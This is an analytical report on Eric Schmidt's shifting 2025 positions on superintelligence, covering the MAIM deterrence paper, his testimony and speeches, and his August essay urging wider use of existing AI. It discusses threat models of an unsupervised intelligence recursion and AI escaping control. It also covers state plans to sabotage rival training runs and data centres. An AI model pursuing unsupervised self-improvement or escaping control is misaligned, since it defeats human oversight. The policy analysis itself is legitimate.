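MAIM, or deterrence by the threat of sabotage, is partly a description and partly a proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues make the bold claim that it "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", because these powers' AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. This is hard to check, since a state that had secretly ruined a rival's training run would have no reason to announce it, and the victim might blame a software bug.

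Hendrycks and colleagues expect a worried state to start with espionage, to learn what its rival is building and where. It might then turn to covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker interferes with training so that the finished model performs badly. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station with cyberweapons. Missile strikes on data centres come next, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, or threats against things the rival values outside AI.

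The plan includes measures to make escalation less likely. Governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a general war. They would build data centres far from cities. They would also agree to inspections, so that states could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. AI systems might carry out these inspections, checking what a project was doing without revealing its secrets. The plan is mainly meant to deter an intelligence recursion that runs with no people involved.

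### Chips, weights and the use of AI

Deterrence works on states, which have something to lose, but not on terrorists, so the nonproliferation part of the plan is meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of terrorists' hands. In the Center for AI Safety's summary, governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers. Companies would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as if they were classified intelligence. Developers would build in safeguards against misuse, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences.

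The nonproliferation part of the plan fits awkwardly with a column Schmidt had written for the Washington Post two months earlier, in January. According to Nolan, he called for American investment in open-source AI to counter DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had surprised the industry. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, including the terrorists that nonproliferation is meant to stop. The two positions are compatible if only the most dangerous models stay closed, but then someone has to decide which models those are.

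The last part, on competitiveness, matters most for judging how far Schmidt moved in August. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces while deterrence holds, and they discuss the diffusion of AI through the military at some length. They want the United States to make more of its own advanced chips, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the supply. They also want the country to admit more foreign AI scientists, write legal rules for AI agents, and soften the economic disruption from automation before it destabilises politics.

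The plan already treated the use of AI as a source of national power. But its priorities were soldiers, chip factories, laws and political stability, and it included little on how a hospital or a small manufacturer would benefit from a model. It was closer to the 2021 commission report than to Ding's argument about ordinary engineers. The August essay could therefore differ considerably from the paper even though both recommended adoption.

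### Why the authors opposed a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission had both reasoned that superintelligence would bring an overwhelming advantage, so the United States should hurry to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues agree about the advantage but reject the call to hurry, because the greater the advantage, the more a rival would risk to prevent it. A Manhattan Project for superintelligence, they write, "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". The original project didn't face this problem, since Germany and Japan knew too little about it to interfere and could hardly have reached New Mexico anyway.

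Calling the paper hawkish or dovish is therefore misleading. It assumes the most dramatic version of what superintelligence could do and raises the possibility of missile strikes on data centres, but it is meant to persuade governments not to race for a monopoly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for the United States to be strong in chips, talent and military AI, but a country with all of these is the one best placed to make a sudden bid for dominance. Chinese planners would have to judge from outside whether they were watching healthy competition or the early stages of a monopoly. The paper draws the line at an intelligence recursion, so the plan depends heavily on whether anyone can detect when one has begun.

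### The objections, and the September reply

Deterrence works only if a state is better off holding back than going ahead. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues doubted that MAIM meets this condition. They pointed out that a state would lose its programme by halting it, which is about what it would lose in an attack.

Suppose that holding back is worth zero. A state that races gains an advantage worth V with probability p. Otherwise it suffers an attack that costs it C on top of the lost project. Racing then pays whenever

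pV > (1 − p)C

If the chance of success (p) is 5%, the extra loss from an attack (C) has to exceed about a nineteenth of the value of the prize (V) to deter the state. When the prize is lasting dominance over every rival, a nineteenth of it is still enormous, and much more than the loss from a wrecked data centre.

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at CAIS, answered this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that deterrence can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. A state that expects sabotage must spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. Threats aimed specifically at a recursion might also push the state towards slower and safer methods. In terms of the inequality, these measures lower p, and the threat of further escalation raises C. The argument is reasonable,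 but it supports a more modest claim. *Against racing to AGI* had similarly concluded in July that deterrence would probably slow progress in AI without halting it for good.

David Abecassis, another critic, worried that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so rivals would recognize the line only after someone had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They added that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without specifying how severe it would have to be, and no state has brought down the US power grid.

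The comparison with the power grid is limited because everyone would know within minutes that a grid had failed, while AI takes over research gradually, inside a company. There may be no particular week when it goes from helping researchers to replacing them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes how a government could exploit this by expanding its computing power and training runs in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. He also gives the counterargument that a rival could signal its limits by escalating gradually too.

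Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that several RAND experts questioned whether sabotage would succeed. They thought cloud computing made it unlikely that a few central sites could be knocked out, and they recalled how badly states had misjudged one another's progress on nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect than software. Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument about hardware in the near term. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings so large and hot that nobody can easily hide them underground, and the supply chains for those chips are fragile.

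But their case depends on projects remaining vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The plan therefore needs security that keeps terrorists from stealing a model but still lets Chinese or American intelligence sabotage one. It is hard to imagine a laboratory's security staff aiming for that, but Delaney lists declining to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that someone who favours MAIM might support.

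The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could lead to war. A government with poor intelligence might attack too early, or attack a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's rules would reduce them. They are partly right, since a frightened state could bomb a data centre even without MAIM. But they also hope that norms will become more accepting of such sabotage, which could make an attack easier to order. Their example of preemption is American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

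Delaney, who wrote after this reply, tried to quantify the dispute. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Given that, he thought it 60% likely that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he thought it 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are personal judgements, and together they give about a 25% chance that all three happen. Because the second estimate covers only attacks that cause a delay, the first two steps already imply a 42% chance of a successful attack. That leaves roughly a one-in-six chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome MAIM is most meant to prevent.

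Neither Schmidt nor Wang signed the September reply, but this is weak evidence about what either thought. Wang had a demanding new job by then, and Schmidt may have left the defence to the paper's lead author. Someone could also lose confidence in MAIM and still accept all of the paper's claims about what superintelligence would do.

### Wang's route from data to superintelligence

On 9 April, five weeks after the paper appeared, Wang and Schmidt testified together about AI and energy before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Neither mentioned MAIM in his opening statement, according to the committee's official record, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025).

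Wang did not mention superintelligence either. He organised his advice under four verbs: dominate, unleash, innovate and promote. He said the United States should dominate by creating a national reserve of government data prepared for AI. It should unleash the technology by having each federal agency start at least one flagship programme using AI agents, for example to process veterans' health paperwork or catch tax fraud. He also wanted a single federal standard for regulating AI, and he wanted American technology promoted in countries that would otherwise buy from China. He cited China's AI+ initiative as evidence that Beijing was mobilising the whole country.

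Most of Wang's April testimony fits the diffusion framing, except for its language of dominance. It also suited Scale AI, which sold data and AI services to the government. We can therefore infer little about Wang's beliefs from the difference between the March paper and the testimony. The committee had asked him about American competitiveness, and it could influence federal agencies but do very little about Chinese sabotage.

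In June, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired Wang, who had warned governments about a race for superintelligence. By the end of the month he was Meta's chief AI officer, leading Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division that aimed to build superintelligence.

Wang's move to Meta did not strictly contradict the paper, which opposed a state's bid for a monopoly and did not ask companies to stop. But Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September that most frontier AI companies were planning for a recursion. Chinese planners would have little reason to care whether a company or a ministry owned the data centre, so by the paper's reasoning, a rival might want to sabotage a successful Meta project. The move shows fairly clearly that Wang took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but it is much less clear that he still gave as much weight to the dangers of competing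 for it.

### Schmidt's message to Congress

Schmidt's testimony on 9 April sounded more like a call to race than the paper had. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that superintelligence could arrive within a decade and that "It is crucial that America get there first." If China got there first, he said, the global balance of power would change in ways that Americans could not predict or deal with, and this worried him more than Taiwan. The chairman, Brett Guthrie, had arranged the hearing after listening to Schmidt present *Genesis* at the Library of Congress. According to the committee's record of his opening remarks, Guthrie said Schmidt's message was that the United States and China were in a contest over "who will win the war for AI".

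Someone can want America to reach superintelligence first and still oppose a crash programme, if they think a steady lead under deterrence is safer than a sudden bid. Schmidt did not explain this to the committee in his five minutes, which he used mainly to ask for electricity. A legislator who knew only the testimony could easily have voted for the Manhattan Project that the paper opposed.

He said data centres would probably need another 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. An average American nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt. He also said that many people expected the industry's share of electricity generation to rise from 3% to 99%, which must be a slip or a transcription error. Another witness, the former deputy energy secretary David Turk, cited a national laboratory's estimate of 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

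The longer *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (Schmidt, 2025) strikes a different balance, giving weight to the use of AI as well as its invention. Schmidt called American leadership in AI "research, development, and deployment" a strategic imperative. He thought China was better organised as a nation, and proposed a technology council in the White House. He also wanted talks with China about shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, but insisted that the United States was in a race and had to win.

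Schmidt had financial interests in some of what he recommended. He asked for fusion energy to become a national priority and told the committee that he and others were investing in it. He also urged significant federal investment in space infrastructure while running the rocket company Relativity Space.

The written testimony contains his clearest explanation of why progress might accelerate. In most sciences an AI has to wait for experiments, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check a proof or run code itself, so a system can generate its own problems, test its answers and train on the results. He called such fields "scale-free" because further progress would need only electricity, which explains his preoccupation with power plants. He expected the gains to spread to physics and economics afterwards, though it is unclear how much a system trained on proofs would learn about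 running a hospital or a war.

### Whose forecast was it?

On 10 April, the day after the hearing, Schmidt spoke at an AI and biotechnology summit in Washington and used the name "San Francisco consensus". He joked that everyone who believed it lived in San Francisco. In the extract from his talk titled *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, he says that AGI, a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, artist or politician, will exist within three to five years. He then says that believers in the consensus expect computers smarter than all humans combined to follow "within six years, just based on scaling".

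News reports almost immediately began treating the consensus as Schmidt's own view. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* presented the six-year timeline as his prediction, and The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) later called the consensus "his theory". Schmidt is partly to blame, because he moved between "we believe, as an industry", "some people think" and plain statements of fact, sometimes within a few sentences, and never said in the April extract that he disagreed.

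He was also loose about recursive self-improvement, which he described in three different ways. A forecast about one of them is little help in predicting the others. In the same talk he said that computers were generating 10% to 20% of the code in the research programmes of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this was "called recursive self improvement". By that definition it had already begun. In his March paper, recursion meant AI research with no people involved. In his written testimony, he described a system training on data that it had produced itself.

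In his TED talk, released in May, Schmidt looked back to AlphaGo's 2016 victory at Go. He said people understood then that the algorithms were new and powerful but did not understand what was about to happen, according to Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. His essay with Thrun had appeared three months after the match. He also argued that people should welcome AI because ageing societies will have too few workers, and he warned about a race for dominance.

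Schmidt repeated the warning in June at the AI+ Expo, a large Washington event run by his think tank, SCSP. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, reported his example of a rival only six months behind the United States. If American progress then put the lead permanently out of reach, he said, the rival would have to consider bombing American data centres. The March paper had made the same argument without the six-month figure. In the same speech he described how he would rebuild the American military around networked drones, which did not require superintelligence.

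Schmidt separated his own view from the consensus most clearly at the RAISE Summit in Paris on 8 July. He said his San Francisco colleagues had convinced themselves that the entire world would change in two to six years, three on average. Sadki's *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes him as adding that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true". His own estimate for superintelligence was "within a decade". RAISE Summit's page, *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, gives his personal estimate as about six years, but that figure is for the transformation of the world, which could happen before superintelligence.

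On 17 July he appeared on the Moonshots podcast and posted about it on LinkedIn. Smith quotes him as saying it was reasonable to predict "specialized AI savants in every field within five years". A savant in one field would not be a superintelligence, which he defined in the same post as intelligence beyond the sum of all humans. He said the natural limit on AI was electricity, not chips, and that the country needed another 92 gigawatts, close to the 96 he gave in his April testimony.

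| Occasion in 2025 | What Schmidt attributed to others or to the industry | What he said in his own voice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April, House hearing | Human-level AI in 3 to 4 years ("some people"); superintelligence possible within a decade ("we believe, as an industry") | AGI's exact arrival is hard to predict; everyone present would live to see superintelligence |
| 10 April, Washington summit | Most programmers replaced within a year; superintelligence within 6 years | AGI within 3 to 5 years, though he presented it as part of the consensus |
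| 8 July, Paris | The world transformed in 2 to 6 years, 3 on average | Superintelligence within a decade; the transformation in about 6 years, according to the organisers |
| 17 July, Moonshots and LinkedIn | | Specialised "savants" in every field within 5 years |

Schmidt's own estimate for superintelligence was fairly stable. He endorsed "within a decade" on behalf of the industry in April and repeated it for himself in July. The shorter timelines that made headlines mostly belonged to other people or referred to something less than superintelligence. This ten-year estimate is therefore a better baseline for judging whether he changed his mind in the August essay than the three or six years of the San Francisco consensus. Even that comparison is imprecise, because "within a decade" could mean 2026 or 2035, and he never said how confident he was.

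## August 2025: the New York Times essay for wider use of existing AI

The essay that Schmidt and Selina Xu published on 19 August gives no date for superintelligence, so readers cannot compare it directly with the ten-year estimate Schmidt gave in Paris six weeks earlier. It discusses China, Xu's specialty, at length. According to Tech Policy Press' *Selina Xu*, she researches technology and geopolitics in the Office of Eric Schmidt and used to report on China for Bloomberg News. She leads the office's work on China and AI policy.

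### The argument in order

In passages reproduced in New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025), Schmidt and Xu write that nobody knows how soon AGI will arrive, and that Silicon Valley has grown so attached to it that it is alienating the public and missing chances to use existing technology. They warn that by being "solely fixated" on AGI, the United States risks falling behind China, which cares much less about surpassing humans and much more about using current AI.

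They describe the industry's approach as "build at all cost". They grant that AI has improved enormously since ChatGPT appeared, already beats the average person at many cognitive tasks, and writes code about as well as a junior developer. But they say there is no clear scientific path to intelligence that surpasses humans. Gains from larger models and more data might slow, and some experts think surpassing human intelligence requires new computing architectures.

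Schmidt and Xu argue that carefully refining and using existing models could already deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI in science, education and health care. They expect useful products to make the public more enthusiastic, which would start a "flywheel". None of this requires halting frontier research. They expect the frontier to keep advancing and want the uses of AI to advance with it.

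The uncertain date of AGI supports the essay's argument less than its place at the start suggests. A hospital that could safely use an existing model to read scans should do so whether AGI is three years away or thirty. And if superintelligence would be decisive, as Schmidt had written in March, not knowing when it will come is no reason to stop preparing for it.

The argument depends on the claim that pursuing AGI takes money, engineers and goodwill away from applications. The evidence for this is thin. OpenAI was as devoted to AGI as any company, yet that same month it said ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The existing models that Schmidt and Xu want Americans to use also came out of the race they criticise. The point about goodwill is more persuasive, because people are unlikely to welcome products from a company that keeps saying most jobs will disappear.

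### What the researchers were asked

The essay's main evidence that AGI may be far off is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society. Schmidt and Xu write that more than three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought current approaches unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. Respondents rated a narrower claim, that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

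Scaling up means applying more chips and data to largely the same methods. A researcher could doubt that this is enough and still expect AGI within a few years, after one or two new ideas. The question also didn't include a date. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Those figures would have supported the claim that the date is uncertain much better than the AAAI survey does, though a 10% chance within two years is still cause for concern.

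The figure of 475 is probably too high as well, because AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired, drew 36% and included a warning about self-selection bias. If the AGI questions drew a share in this range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and roughly 110 to 200 of those were doubters.

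Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. University researchers cannot afford frontier training runs, which gives them some reason to hope that progress does not depend on scale. Company executives have the opposite incentive. On 28 March, Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with forecasts by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and noted that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and power.

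Other parts of the AAAI report give the essay mixed support. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This fits the essay's remark about new architectures. But according to the chapter on embodied AI, there is so far no intrinsic obstacle to building agents that match or exceed human performance in the physical world. Asked about priorities, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. That result is the closest to the essay's theme, although it doesn't concern feasibility.

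Respondents may also have understood "AGI" in quite different ways. A 2026 commentary in Nature argued that generally intelligent AI already existed. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, its reasoning was that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide.

The survey had been public since March. AIhub (2025) reproduced a post of 1 March in which Subbarao Kambhampati, a member of the AAAI panel, announced that the report was available. AAAI's outgoing president presented it at the society's conference, which ended on 4 March, and Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, gave the number of respondents on 7 March. Schmidt's paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, came out on 5 March, four days after Kambhampati's post, and Nolan covered it the next day. The survey was also in the mainstream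 press before Schmidt told Congress in April that America had to reach superintelligence first. He may well have read the survey late, but it was not something researchers learned between March and August.

### Spending, Chinese deployment and public opinion

Schmidt and Xu accurately reported the spending figures other people had given, but some of those people had a stake in the numbers. Amodei said in a summer 2024 interview that he expected training a leading model to cost $10 billion or even $100 billion, and he was raising money to pay for such training. The claim that Meta was offering $100 million signing bonuses came from Altman, whose staff Meta was trying to hire. Meta's technology chief told employees that only a few leaders had received offers of that size, and that these were not simple signing bonuses.

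The cost of data centres is weaker evidence of a fixation on AGI, because data centres also run existing models for customers. If Americans used AI as widely as Schmidt and Xu want, the country would need more data centres. A month earlier, Schmidt had complained that the United States was building too little to power them. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the country had built only two nuclear stations in 30 years.

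Schmidt and Xu list uses of AI in China, including in the app WeChat, hospitals, electric cars and home appliances. They also mention contests in which farmers try to improve AI tools for the harvest, and the popularity of Quark, an Alibaba assistant that offers medical advice. Their account is broadly right, since Tencent had added DeepSeek's model to WeChat's search in February 2025 and many Chinese hospitals had installed the model too. Quark's popularity is weaker evidence, because it was already a popular browser and search app when Alibaba relaunched it as an AI assistant that March.

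However, a list of deployments cannot show that China was ahead in using AI. China's official internet statistics agency counted 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, or about 18% of the population. In the American survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of adults had used it by August 2024. The two surveys differ in method, but the gap is large. China's lead is clearer in factories, where it installed about half of the world's new industrial robots in 2023, though many of those robots use little AI. Schmidt and Xu could have made the more careful argument that China was ahead in industry and catching up elsewhere.

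The essay's claim that the Chinese public is more optimistic about AI is well supported. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but that would hardly explain a gap of 44 points.

Their explanation for the optimism is much more doubtful. They write that the Chinese are more optimistic "as a result" of seeing AI deployed around them. But when Ipsos asked the same question for a survey published in January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed. That was almost a year before ChatGPT was released and two years before the AI+ initiative, so most of the gap existed before the deployments supposed to have caused it. American opinion is also hard to reconcile with the flywheel.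 The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 51% in 2024, while Americans' use of AI grew enormously.

The essay's firsthand observations are of grandparents and small children gasping at the exhibits and playing with humanoid robots at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Schmidt spoke there on the opening day, 26 July, and called for the United States and China to cooperate on the risks of AI. Visitors to a technology fair that the government promotes are mostly people who already like technology, so the families' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how the rest of the country feels about technology.

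### The AI+ initiative and its targets

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the AI+ initiative in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024. The name recalls Internet+, a 2015 programme that encouraged traditional industries to move online. For more than a year AI+ was mainly a slogan, with some pilot projects. Li's cabinet, the State Council, approved a detailed plan on 31 July 2025 and published it on 26 August, a week after Schmidt and Xu's essay.

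The plan covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target of more than 70% "penetration" for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have become an "intelligent" economy and society. The plan does not define penetration precisely. If a phone counts because it has an AI assistant that its owner never opens, officials could reach 90% without much effect on productivity. A count of devices also cannot measure how far engineers change the way work gets done, which is what matters in Ding's theory.

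As well as wider use of existing models, AI+ calls for better basic models, more computing power and faster scientific discovery with AI. Several Chinese companies were openly pursuing AGI at the time. DeepSeek's founder had named it as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive told investors in February 2025 that it was his first priority. Schmidt's own think tank, SCSP, had drawn attention in January to China's AGI programmes.

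Schmidt and Xu's description therefore fits the Chinese government's priorities better than the ambitions of China's best laboratories. It is also unclear how freely the government chose these priorities. American export controls limited the supply of advanced chips, and a country that cannot train the largest models has good reason to focus on using smaller ones. If the shortage eased, China might well invest more in frontier models, and the contrast in the essay would weaken.

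### Washington's plan and the release of GPT-5

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. It proposed more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy, and much of it concerned faster permits for data centres and power lines. But it also had a section on adoption, which identified the bottleneck in many cases as slow uptake in large, established organisations rather than a lack of models. The remedies included places where firms could test AI under lighter rules, and common standards for using it in fields such as health care and farming. The administration also wanted to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies.

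Much of what Schmidt and Xu recommended was already official policy when they wrote. They were criticizing Silicon Valley, and one could fairly read them as pushing companies to catch up with the government. It is less fair to describe the whole nation as fixated on AGI.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, twelve days before the essay. Altman had compared it to having an expert with a doctorate in every subject, but many users found it only a small improvement on the models they had. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer made it look worse. OpenAI also withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, that some users were attached to, but restored it for paying customers within days.

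GPT-5 was disappointing mostly relative to expectations. The evaluation group METR estimated that it had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, roughly in line with the trend of previous years. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary school students. These results gave little reason to push back AI timelines in August, and some reason to bring them forward.

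Goldman (2025) wrote in late August that Silicon Valley had turned decisively to pragmatism. In January Altman had said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but by August he thought the term was not very useful. Schmidt and Xu published their essay during this shift, but they may not have been reacting to it. They drew on a July visit to Shanghai, and newspaper opinion essays often take weeks to prepare, so they could have settled on the argument before GPT-5 came out.

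### March and August side by side

We can use the five questions from the start of the report to compare the two texts without deciding whether Schmidt had become a sceptic.

| Question | March paper | August essay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon? | No date; researchers now anticipate superintelligence | AGI's date uncertain; no clear path past human intelligence | No date contradicted, but much more doubt |
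| How decisive? | Sole possession could bring lasting dominance | Existing models can already deliver many of AGI's civilian benefits | Not contradicted; different subject |
| What is the bottleneck? | Chips above all, with adoption also important | Use of existing models and public enthusiasm | Re-weighted; contradicted on scaling |
| What is China doing? | Governments are in a "bitter race" for capability | China is far less interested in AGI than in applications | Partly contradicted |
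| What should be done? | Deter bids for monopoly, restrict dangerous AI, compete | Spread existing AI as the frontier advances | Re-weighted; opposition to a headlong race unchanged |

The clearest conflict is over scaling. In March Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the link between computing power and performance had held across fifteen orders of magnitude, and concluded that more computing power would continue to drive progress. In August Schmidt and Xu relayed a worry that this trend might falter. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a trend can hold for decades and then stop, but they would leave readers with different expectations about whether more chips will keep producing better models.

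The abstract of the March paper says AI researchers anticipate superintelligence, but the August essay says most of them doubt that current methods will reach AGI. Both statements can be true, because researchers could expect superintelligence eventually and through other methods. Like most advocates, Schmidt endorsed whichever view supported his argument at the time.

The changed view of China weakens Schmidt's April testimony more than it weakens the March proposal. MAIM depends on China fearing an American superintelligence, whether or not China wants its own. Even if Beijing were concentrating on factories and hospitals, it might still sabotage an American project that threatened to dominate it. In April, however, Schmidt warned Congress about what would happen if China reached superintelligence first, and that warning loses much of its urgency if China is barely trying.

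On the question of how decisive superintelligence would be, the essay leaves the March view standing, and Schmidt could have believed both texts.

Schmidt objected to a headlong race in both texts, but his reasons changed almost completely. In March, Hendrycks and colleagues observed that large corporations were financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. The danger then was that such projects might provoke a rival and lead to war, or escape control. By August, Schmidt's objection was that they cost too much and put the public off.

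He also changed his terms. The March paper had dismissed "AGI" as a vague label and built its argument on superintelligence. The August essay uses "AGI" throughout, interchangeably with intelligence that surpasses humans. This makes the essay look like a bigger retreat than it was. It expresses doubt about whether chatbots will soon match people at everything, but not about whether superintelligence would upset the balance of power.

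### How readers took it

A post on the blog New Savanna greeted the essay with "Amen" but argued that it should have gone further. The post called the industry's commitment to machine learning crazy and complained that it left other approaches short of research money and trained people. The blogger wanted new architectures funded for their own sake, whereas Schmidt and Xu had mentioned them only as something experts thought AGI might need.

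Goldman came closest to pointing out a reversal, listing Schmidt's April remarks among examples of Silicon Valley's earlier enthusiasm for AGI. But this contrasts the essay with Schmidt's speeches, not with the March paper. The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because Schmidt had presented the April forecast as part of the San Francisco consensus.

In October Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, ended a favourable account of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay's warning about China. The warning fits that account well, and readers would not have guessed that one of the essay's authors had spent the spring promoting a deterrence plan for superintelligence. Neither Wladawsky-Berger nor New Savanna's author mentioned the March paper.

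Wladawsky-Berger also quoted a Wall Street Journal article that made much the same comparison between the two countries and reported that Xi Jinping wanted China's AI industry "strongly oriented toward applications". The Journal treated this as a gamble, because China could end up far behind in the most important technology of the century if AGI arrives and brings the military advantages its enthusiasts expect. The American government would be taking the same gamble if it followed Schmidt and Xu's advice too literally.

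## September 2025 to March 2026: Schmidt argues both positions

In September, Schmidt repeated much of the August essay's argument at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference for investors and technology founders. He said that China, contrary to his expectations, was applying AI to everything it could instead of pursuing AGI. He attributed this partly to American export controls, which had left China short of the best chips, and partly to China's capital markets, which could not raise the money for giant data centres. He wanted the United States to compete with China in everyday products while still pursuing AGI, and he pointed out that some of the steps to AGI were still unsolved.

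### What superintelligence still needed

Schmidt was more specific about the unsolved steps that autumn, at an investment conference in Saudi Arabia with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who runs the start-up World Labs. Moonshots Podcast (2025) released the conversation in early November. The host, entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, asked when superintelligence would arrive. Schmidt said his San Francisco colleagues expected it within three to four years, perhaps because of "the weather or the drugs", but added, "I personally think it'll be longer than that."

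Schmidt concluded that real superintelligence would probably need another algorithmic breakthrough, and he gave two technical reasons. First, a mathematician who proves something can base the next proof on it, but today's systems cannot quickly feed what they have worked out back into themselves. Second, they train against fixed objectives, such as getting the right answer to a problem, whereas creative people often change what they are looking for as they go. His example was an expert in one field who notices that a familiar mechanism would solve a problem in a completely different one. A system could in principle find such connections by trying every combination, but Schmidt thought the cost would be "insane", with electricity already running short.

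In August, Schmidt and Xu had relayed other people's doubts about current architectures, and now Schmidt expressed similar doubts as his own. His statement is weaker evidence about timing than it seems, because nobody can schedule a breakthrough. With so many researchers looking for one, it could come in a year or in fifteen, so someone who thinks an idea is missing should be less sure of any date, early or late.

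Later in the same conversation, Diamandis suggested that AI might be able to "solve everything" within five years, and Schmidt answered, "I think it's likely to occur." He then narrowed the claim. He expected the greatest gains in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the results, and thought the physical world would take longer. Li disagreed with the five-year estimate even for mathematics and physics, because much of science consists of finding new questions. Schmidt's two answers are just about compatible if "everything" means everything a computer can check, but listeners could have taken either one as his forecast.

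Schmidt also said it was "highly unlikely" that people would be largely uninvolved in any breakout of machine intelligence. In March he had put his name to a plan whose main purpose was to deter an intelligence recursion with no people in it. He may have meant only that people will keep working alongside such systems, and a remark made on stage is limited evidence of his views. But if he thought an unsupervised recursion was that unlikely, there would be much less reason to threaten to sabotage data centres.

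Schmidt's advice to the governments in the audience drew on both positions. He said that if superintelligence came, it would come from the American companies building the largest data centres, and its value would be infinite, so other countries should pick a side, ideally the United States, and work with its firms. He thought Europe's energy costs ruled out very large data centres there. He also predicted that the gains from AI would go disproportionately to early adopters and well-run countries, and he worried that Africa would lag because it lacked stable governments and strong universities. This is fairly close to Ding's argument about skills and institutions. Schmidt said he was biased towards Google and had invested in Li's company. It builds models of the physical world, and he had just said that area would take longest.

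### The warning at Harvard

On 1 December Schmidt spoke to students at a Harvard Kennedy School forum moderated by Graham Allison, his co-author on the 2020 essay about China. He focused on controlling AI. He said that as computers came closer to learning on their own, someone would have to raise a hand and say, "We just went too far." He admitted that nobody had agreed where that point was.

The Harvard Crimson reported that Schmidt predicted recursive self-improvement within four years, which would mean by the end of 2029. But in the remarks it quoted, he said only that "the belief is that this is coming" and that it "is not true today". He could believe the four-year prediction and still think superintelligence would take longer than people in San Francisco expected, because the first self-improving system would not necessarily be vastly better than humans at nearly everything.

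At Harvard, Schmidt sounded much more confident about scaling than he had a few weeks earlier in Saudi Arabia, where he said that superintelligence would probably need something besides scale. He told the students that more data, electricity and chips produce new abilities "one after the other", and he thought this was happening very quickly. Both claims can be true, since bigger models may keep getting better without ever becoming able to change their own objectives. He didn't make that distinction for the students, who would have needed it to judge how worried to be.

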